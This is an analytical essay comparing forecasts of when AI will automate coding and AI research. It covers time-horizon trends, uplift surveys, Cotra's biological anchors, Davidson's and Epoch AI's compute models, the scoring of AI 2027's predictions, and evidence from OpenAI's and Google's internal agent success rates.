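The three methods use different data, so an error in METR's tasks would not affect the revenue figures. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they already had views about when AC would arrive. The data allow a wide range of parameter values, so someone with a date in mind could unintentionally choose values that produce a similar date with each method. In the three-parameter model, for example, changing only the present uplift from 4 to 1.04 moves AC from September 2027 to April 2030.

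AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

The methods also share the rest of the model. Each one sets only how much effective compute AC needs, and the same projections of compute and staff then determine when a company reaches that amount. If those projections are too high, all three dates will be too early but will still agree. A better test would be for people outside the group to choose the inputs for each method separately, without seeing the others' answers.

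### Whether uplift can show that AI needs no coders

One reader objected that speeding up human coders, by however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them. AI could multiply a programmer's output by 32 and still produce nothing without the programmer. Someone replied on the blog that AI is gradually taking over the coding and will eventually do all of it, so the speed-up is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to that point. The reader answered that a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an AI is doing something different from a manager who just asks for a result, and that good programmers might pass a 32-fold speed-up before any manager could do without them.

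The simple model's formula supports the objection, because an uplift of 20 corresponds to AI doing 95% of the coding, and the other 5% might include planning the work and noticing when the AI has gone wrong. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task. That assumption is plausible, but no uplift survey can confirm it.

Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show a wide gap between reported uplift and the ability to replace staff. Its staff reported a fourfold uplift, but in a separate survey only one of 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and understanding the organisation's priorities. In June, Anthropic still judged its newer model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research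 and development.

Halstead also suggests that judgement and reliability could become the bottleneck if they improve more slowly than technical skill, which would slow the trend before it reaches AC. The trend already includes their effect so far, because poor judgement and unreliable behaviour reduce uplift. The reader who raised the objection suggested measuring independence more directly by finding out how much coding experience the staff had at small companies that have shipped software.

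## Comparing the results with compute-threshold models

The AI Futures Model now has three ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs, all of which extrapolate from AI's past performance or revenue. Compute-threshold models estimate the requirement without extrapolating from either, then find the year when the projected supply reaches it.

Compute-threshold models have an advantage for long-range forecasts because people could measure computing power decades before there were AI agents to test. Epoch AI describes compute as a concrete proxy for the vaguer question of when powerful AI will arrive. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project thinks the approach has a surprisingly good track record. But Hans Moravec, who also used it, first predicted 2010 and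 later 2040, and the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave have not yet arrived. So far, we can say only that these predictions look better than most others from the same period.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI means AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The estimates she trusted most start from the human brain and multiply three quantities:

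training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience each training example takes. N is the number of training examples, which rises with model size.

If the model needs 10^15 examples, training takes 10^31 FLOP when each example lasts one second and 10^38 FLOP when each lasts 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Cotra's median estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP because they assume different example lengths, and she named this length, H, as her biggest source of uncertainty.

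Her highest estimate, 10^41 FLOP, is the total computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved, if the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm. She gave 65% of the weight to the brain-based estimates and 25% to estimates from evolution, the human genome and a human lifetime. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any of these.

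A threshold model therefore has its own version of the target-horizon problem. A tenfold longer horizon, H, requires ten times the compute in Cotra's formula, and a tenfold longer time horizon requires about 16 times the effective compute in the running example. The rates are similar, but H describes the training examples, while the time horizon describes the tasks the trained model can finish.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats these two horizons as the same. It argues that METR's results rule out an H of seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not generally intelligent. But pretraining uses very short examples, and agents built on pretrained models can finish tasks that take people hours, which is a reason to take Cotra's lower estimates more seriously.

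### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and modeled the supply of compute more fully. Its Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, the compute a dollar buys, and the dollars a company spends.

Davidson also estimated how gradually automation would arrive. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with only human investment, and about five if AI also helps improve software and hardware and raise economic output.

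Feedback from AI's own work saves much less time in Kwa's simpler model than in Davidson's, about nine months at its midpoint values. This is partly because Davidson expected slow growth without AI, which left more years for AI to save. His model also lets AI speed up chip design and increase the money available for training, while Kwa's takes compute growth as given.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the growth of compute depends on the whole economy. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for chips, chip factories and research, which lead to more automation. The model uses Davidson's gap. Once AI starts to noticeably affect the economy, the share of tasks it can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, up to 100%.

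Greenblatt, reviewing *GATE* for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at showing how income from automation could pay for more chip factories. METR notes that neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model tracks this feedback. However, *GATE*'s default results are closer to an ideal than to a projection of company behaviour, because a single planner who can foresee the effects of every investment chooses how much to spend. Users can add uncertainty about AI's returns, which would make the planner more cautious.

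### What the methods have in common

Much of the structure of hybrid models comes from these earlier models. Both kinds of model use effective compute, and both assume that AI takes over a growing share of tasks, that the remaining tasks limit total output, and that further research gains become harder to find.

Their assumptions about automation are therefore directly comparable. In Kwa's model, increasing the automated share of AI research tasks from 20% to 99% takes between 4 and 11 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and about 7 at the midpoint. Davidson's best guess of 4, for a similar range of cognitive tasks, is at the fast end of Kwa's range. At the growth rate Kwa assumes until 2029, the difference between 4 and 7 orders of magnitude is about two and a half years.

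The models differ mainly in how they estimate the effective compute that AC requires. The AI Futures Model uses the time horizon, but one of its builders told a reader that it could use biological anchors instead. He had wanted a second source for the estimate to make the forecast more robust but ran out of time before the launch.

A forecaster could thus keep the rest of the model and replace only the requirement. AI Futures Project prefers benchmark trends because it thinks that by 2025 they had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. A requirement can also come from a theory of training. In its threshold model, Epoch AI replaces Cotra's anchors with its own "Direct Approach" and combines the result with projections of software progress, investment and compute.

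### One supply path with two requirements

If Kwa's starting rates for compute (2.6-fold a year) and software efficiency (fivefold) both hold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

In the running example, the horizon reaches one work-year in June 2029. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year instead of twelvefold, that date corresponds to a requirement of about 2,900 times the effective compute of May 2026. Now suppose a forecaster who starts from the brain concludes that the requirement is 1,000 times higher. The extra time is:

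log(1,000) / log(13) = 2.7 years

The date moves to February 2032. So a very large disagreement about the compute requirement changes the date moderately, as long as supply keeps growing this fast.

A rough conversion to Cotra's units shows where these two requirements fall among her anchors. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Astral Codex Ten gives a growth rate for effective compute of 10.7-fold a year. If that rate held from 2020 on, the largest training run in May 2026 was equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The table estimates when each requirement would be met on two supply paths. On the slower path, growth falls to sixfold a year in May 2029.

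| Requirement | FLOP with 2020 methods | 13-fold growth throughout | Sixfold growth from May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, short training examples | 10^31 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Running example | 4 × 10^32 | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| 1,000 times the running example | 4 × 10^35 | February 2032 | May 2033 |
| Brain, long training examples | 10^38 | April 2034 | May 2036 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | December 2036 | Early 2040 |

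The running example's requirement is near the lower end of the brain-based range, and the higher requirement is close to the Full Takeoff Model's default of 10^36 FLOP. These dates illustrate only the effect of changing the requirement. The anchors are for TAI, while the running example is for automating coding, which should need less compute.

The later dates also assume that hardware and software keep improving quickly for a decade. The slowdown delays the date for the 1,000-fold higher requirement by 15 months and the date for the evolution anchor by more than three years. If growth fell further, to twofold a year, each additional factor of 1,000 would take ten years.

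### The published dates

| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, overall view | 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| Cotra, overall view | August 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | 2040 at his chosen settings; 2043 median |
| Full Takeoff Model with updated inputs | Cited December 2025 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
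| *GATE*, median parameters | 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2034 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, two methods | April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | August 2027; December 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's parameters | December 2025 | AC | Late 2030 |
| METR, simpler model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Lifland, overall view | April 2026 | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2033 |
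| Lifland and colleagues, overall view | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 |

The 2040 date at Davidson's settings, the updated range and the *GATE* date come from AI Futures Project. The August 2022 revision comes from *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those from a forecasting tournament.

The forecasts in the first and last rows are more than 20 years apart, but they differ in more than method. Cotra wrote six years earlier about an AI that would transform the economy, while the last row is about AI research at one company and assumes no deliberate slowdown. Automating research could come years before automating everything else, since a company can use AI on its own software without waiting for other industries to change.

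Comparing *GATE*'s date of 2034 with Lifland's of about 2033 is fairer, because both milestones cover a broad range of work. The two dates are close, but Lifland's is his personal judgement after considering a model, whereas *GATE*'s comes directly from the simulation.

Cotra's model also forecasts a slightly different event from her overall view. It estimates when someone could obtain enough compute to train TAI, not when a company would finish building it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gives a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

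### How one input moved the dates

The dates were late mainly because the projected supply of effective compute was too low. Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 comparison by John Crox, based on Epoch AI data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their projections for spending and the price of compute were fairly close. Their largest error was in software efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

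Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built, but said she had spent the least time on this part of her model. Progress was faster than she assumed, with the compute needed for a given level of frontier performance halving roughly every eight months. Later research found that apparent software progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones.

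The growth rate has a large effect on the date even if the requirement stays the same. The Full Takeoff Model's default requirement of 10^36 FLOP is 13 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the requirement after 23 years, in 2043. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 13 years and gets there in early 2033. This calculation ignores any acceleration from AI's own work, but its two dates roughly match the original and updated forecasts.

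This error affects hybrid models less, because a lower estimate of past growth also lowers their compute requirement. A threshold model's requirement is based on the brain or on theory, so correcting the growth rate doesn't change it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for software progress and compute prices instead of ranges. This made its forecast overconfident, with little probability on dates that many forecasters now consider likely. Kwa's simulations have a similar weakness because they use a single path for compute.

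### Which requirement to use

A compute requirement based on the brain doesn't depend on whether METR has enough long tasks or how it scores cheating, but the range is very wide. Cotra's short-example estimate and the evolution estimate are ten orders of magnitude apart. Astral Codex Ten finds that this spread matters less than it seems, because the high and low anchors roughly balance. Keeping only the brain estimate with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This makes the central date fairly stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

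Evidence can narrow the range only slowly. Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP because a model already trained with that much compute had not transformed the economy. She also lowered the probability of requirements up to 10^27, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such training if they expected it to work. Larger training runs can rule out more of the low end in the same way, but a run that falls short doesn't show whether ten times as much compute would be enough.

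Time-horizon forecasts can be checked earlier than compute-threshold models. The running example predicts a horizon of about 25 hours in May 2027, and a clear miss would be a reason to revise the forecast years before its final date. However, it is difficult to choose a final horizon that reflects ability outside the benchmark. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

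The time horizon trend is also less reliable for more distant forecasts. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. Time horizon data go back to 2019, so by this rule the trend is a reasonable guide until about 2033. That covers most current forecasts of AC, but not the 2040s, which matter to forecasters who expect slow progress.

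For AC, the horizon or coding uplift is therefore the better source for the main estimate, because new measurements can correct it. Biological anchors are more useful for checking whether the resulting requirement is far out of range. Karnofsky defends Cotra's method in similar terms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, although he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. The bounds still depend on the supply forecast, as the error in software progress showed.

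### What neither method can rule out

Threshold and hybrid models both need forecasts of the same chips and software progress, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement among the AI Futures Model's three ways of setting the requirement. Both types of model also treat software progress as a single multiplier on compute, regardless of scale.

Another common weakness is that the models don't account for limits on data. Davidson's model leaves out training data and environments, *GATE* omits the availability and quality of data, and the AI Futures Model doesn't allow for data shortages. If companies ran short of good training tasks for long projects, effective compute could reach either kind of requirement without producing the expected capability.

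The writer Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast mostly restates an assumption that computing power will keep growing, since steady growth eventually passes any finite requirement. The same objection applies to time-horizon forecasts, because a horizon that keeps doubling eventually passes any finite target. In both cases, the forecaster assumes that today's methods would suffice with enough effective compute.

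Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected biological anchors because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such change had happened by 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. But a new approach could still make AI research automation arrive sooner, and if today's methods can't automate the remaining work, it could arrive much later than either kind of model predicts.

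## Checking the forecasts against what has happened

Neither an automated coder (AC) nor a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists yet, so nobody can score the forecast dates for them. But some of the forecasters' earlier predictions were for dates that have now passed, and readers can check whether those predictions were more accurate than a simpler rule. Readers also need to know which parameters the forecasters changed after seeing the data. A model whose doubling time was re-estimated in April 2026 will match the horizons measured up to then, so only an older, unchanged version gives a fair test.

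### How AI 2027 has scored

AI 2027 is easy to grade because it includes many dated numbers. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's valuation reached that level around October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which is a pace of roughly one third.

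| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of the model | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the published graph | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |

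Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category and got an overall pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarise as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They trust these higher figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. They didn't want compute to dominate the score because they are more uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it.

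AI's speed-up of software research, or uplift, was well behind the forecast pace, mostly because AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the starting level. It explains that it set its early-2025 estimate before METR's developer study found that AI was slowing people down. Suppose a forecaster believes uplift is 1.2 and predicts 1.5 a year later, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. It has risen by two thirds of the predicted amount, but measured from the original estimate of 1.2, it hasn't risen at all. One of the graders similarly said, in a reply quoted by the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, that the low uplift score mainly reflected a revised level rather than a slower rate.

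Other forecasters also expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little AI revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on the benchmark by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. Respondents also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue.

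In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The group had also changed its method, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench. It also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, which probably had the opposite effect. The biggest miss in the new grading was public awareness of AI, which had not risen as predicted, according to one survey. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

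### Why rescaling gives only a rough date

The authors use the pace to rescale the scenario. AI 2027 has coding automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives a new date:

| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 |
| 66% | Highest average by category | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 |
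| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the date by 11 months. Rescaling also assumes the same pace will continue, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in compute and staff to slow. At a pace of 65%, simple rescaling puts the period between automated coding and superintelligence at late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Model, which allows for the slowdown, puts it at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

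Using a single pace also treats the measures as interchangeable. In the scenario, progress during 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, so uplift matters much more for that year than a company's valuation does. Revenue could stay on schedule even if that speedup never happened.

Kokotajlo gave the method little weight. At a pace of 75%, it predicted AC in mid-2027, but he moved his August forecast only one month earlier because of it. By November he was much more confident of an early date, and Mother Jones quotes him saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". His group based that revision mainly on METR's report on Anthropic, not on how AI 2027 had scored.

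### Exponential and superexponential forecasts since April 2025

The simplest rule for comparison is a constant doubling time. The table starts from AI 2027's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and applies three rules available at the time: METR's long-run trend and AI 2027's exponential and superexponential curves. It leaves out any speed-up from AI's own research.

| Date | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | Estimate from METR's data |
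|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 minutes | 32 minutes | 33 minutes | 25 minutes (GPT-5) |
| April 2026 | 56 minutes | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| November 2026 | 1.9 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | Roughly 7 to 10 hours |

The November estimate is a rough conversion from the reported work-week horizon.

When GPT-5 came out, its result matched the slowest of the three rules. tdo (2025) posted the figure in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter called it strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve. Eight months later, Mythos Preview's result was above all three rules. A forecaster who had changed curves after either model would have been misled.

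By November 2026 the 207-day rule's forecast was too low by a factor of about four or five. The other two rules gave forecasts on either side of the estimate, both within a factor of two. So the record supports a shorter doubling time than the long-run trend, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

The steeper curve in AI 2027's published graph contained an error and did much worse. It reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2's was probably between 1 and 1.5 hours.

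The central model run looked accurate in early 2026, when its pace was 1.04, but its predicted horizon then rose very steeply. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that it would reach about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November the actual horizon was still 12 to 17 times shorter. At a doubling time of four months, it would need another 14 to 16 months to reach 120 hours. A plain exponential would also have done well on the early part of the curve, so the pace of 1.04 was weak evidence for the superexponential part.

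Changes in the horizon may also misrepresent changes in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new estimates, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this also holds at 80% reliability, some of the growth up to mid-2025 took only small gains in ability, and the growth since then took larger ones.

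### Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google

All of these comparisons use benchmarks. Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in actual AI research and how quickly it is improving.

In September, OpenAI published its coding agents' success rates on researchers' real tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person, and it updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. From both sets of results, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

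For comparison, he estimated the benchmark horizon from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates the gap with the original AI 2027 scenario at more than a hundredfold.

A fixed gap would only push back the forecast dates, since even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening at Google too.

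Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail. He also questions how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, discusses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. A critic had told him that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all imply very short timelines. Hanania answers that such graphs can mislead and that he prefers to look at markets. But markets can't show whether METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company, so his answer doesn't add to Naam's evidence.

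### How OpenAI counted success

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

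The November report used a stricter measure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, and OpenAI had updated its methodology. Combining the September and November figures into one trend would therefore mix two different measures.

On the November measure, OpenAI estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of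 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The average can therefore change when people hand over different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would make the agents' progress look faster than it was. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. If tasks also became harder within each length band, the agents' progress would look slower than it was.

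### Whether the gap is widening

The published rates allow a rough check of Naam's growth claim. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its task length and fits METR's success curve through the two resulting points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
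| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's claim holds at 80% reliability but not at 50%, where the internal horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark horizon. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. In METR's data up to early 2025, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate.

The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of less than six minutes in March and a doubling time of about four and a half months. Neither band is close to 80% success, so the estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks would give a better estimate, but seven months is still a short period to measure a trend.

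OpenAI's benchmark scores kept rising during this time. Its own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, OpenAI's rate means that the 80% benchmark horizon doubles every 3.7 months. If internal horizons double only every 19 months, the benchmark trend can continue and still be a poor guide to when coding will be automated.

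### What a gap changes in a forecast

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from whose time the hours measure. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, adjusting for this difference reduces the gap to two- to sevenfold. Greenblatt had estimated a two- to threefold gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen company work.

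The gap's effect on a forecast also depends on how much the target horizon already allows for real work being harder. Lifland's target for the superhuman coder, which the running example reaches in mid-2030, was ten work-years. That included a twentyfold allowance for harder real work, without which the target was about 1,000 hours. If the internal horizon starts at OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it reaches 1,000 hours in September 2030. So a forecaster who had used Lifland's target would hardly need to change the date.

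The example's own target of one work-year allows for much less, since dividing it by 33 gives about 60 hours of real work at OpenAI. A forecaster who keeps this target has to believe that a company could replace all its coders with an AI that is 80% reliable on tasks that take a week and a half. If the target should instead be a full year of real work, the 33-fold gap adds five doublings and moves the date from June 2029 to February 2031.

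A difference in growth rates matters far more. The internal horizon would reach Lifland's 1,000 hours in September 2031 with a doubling time of five months, but not until 2045 with one of 19 months.
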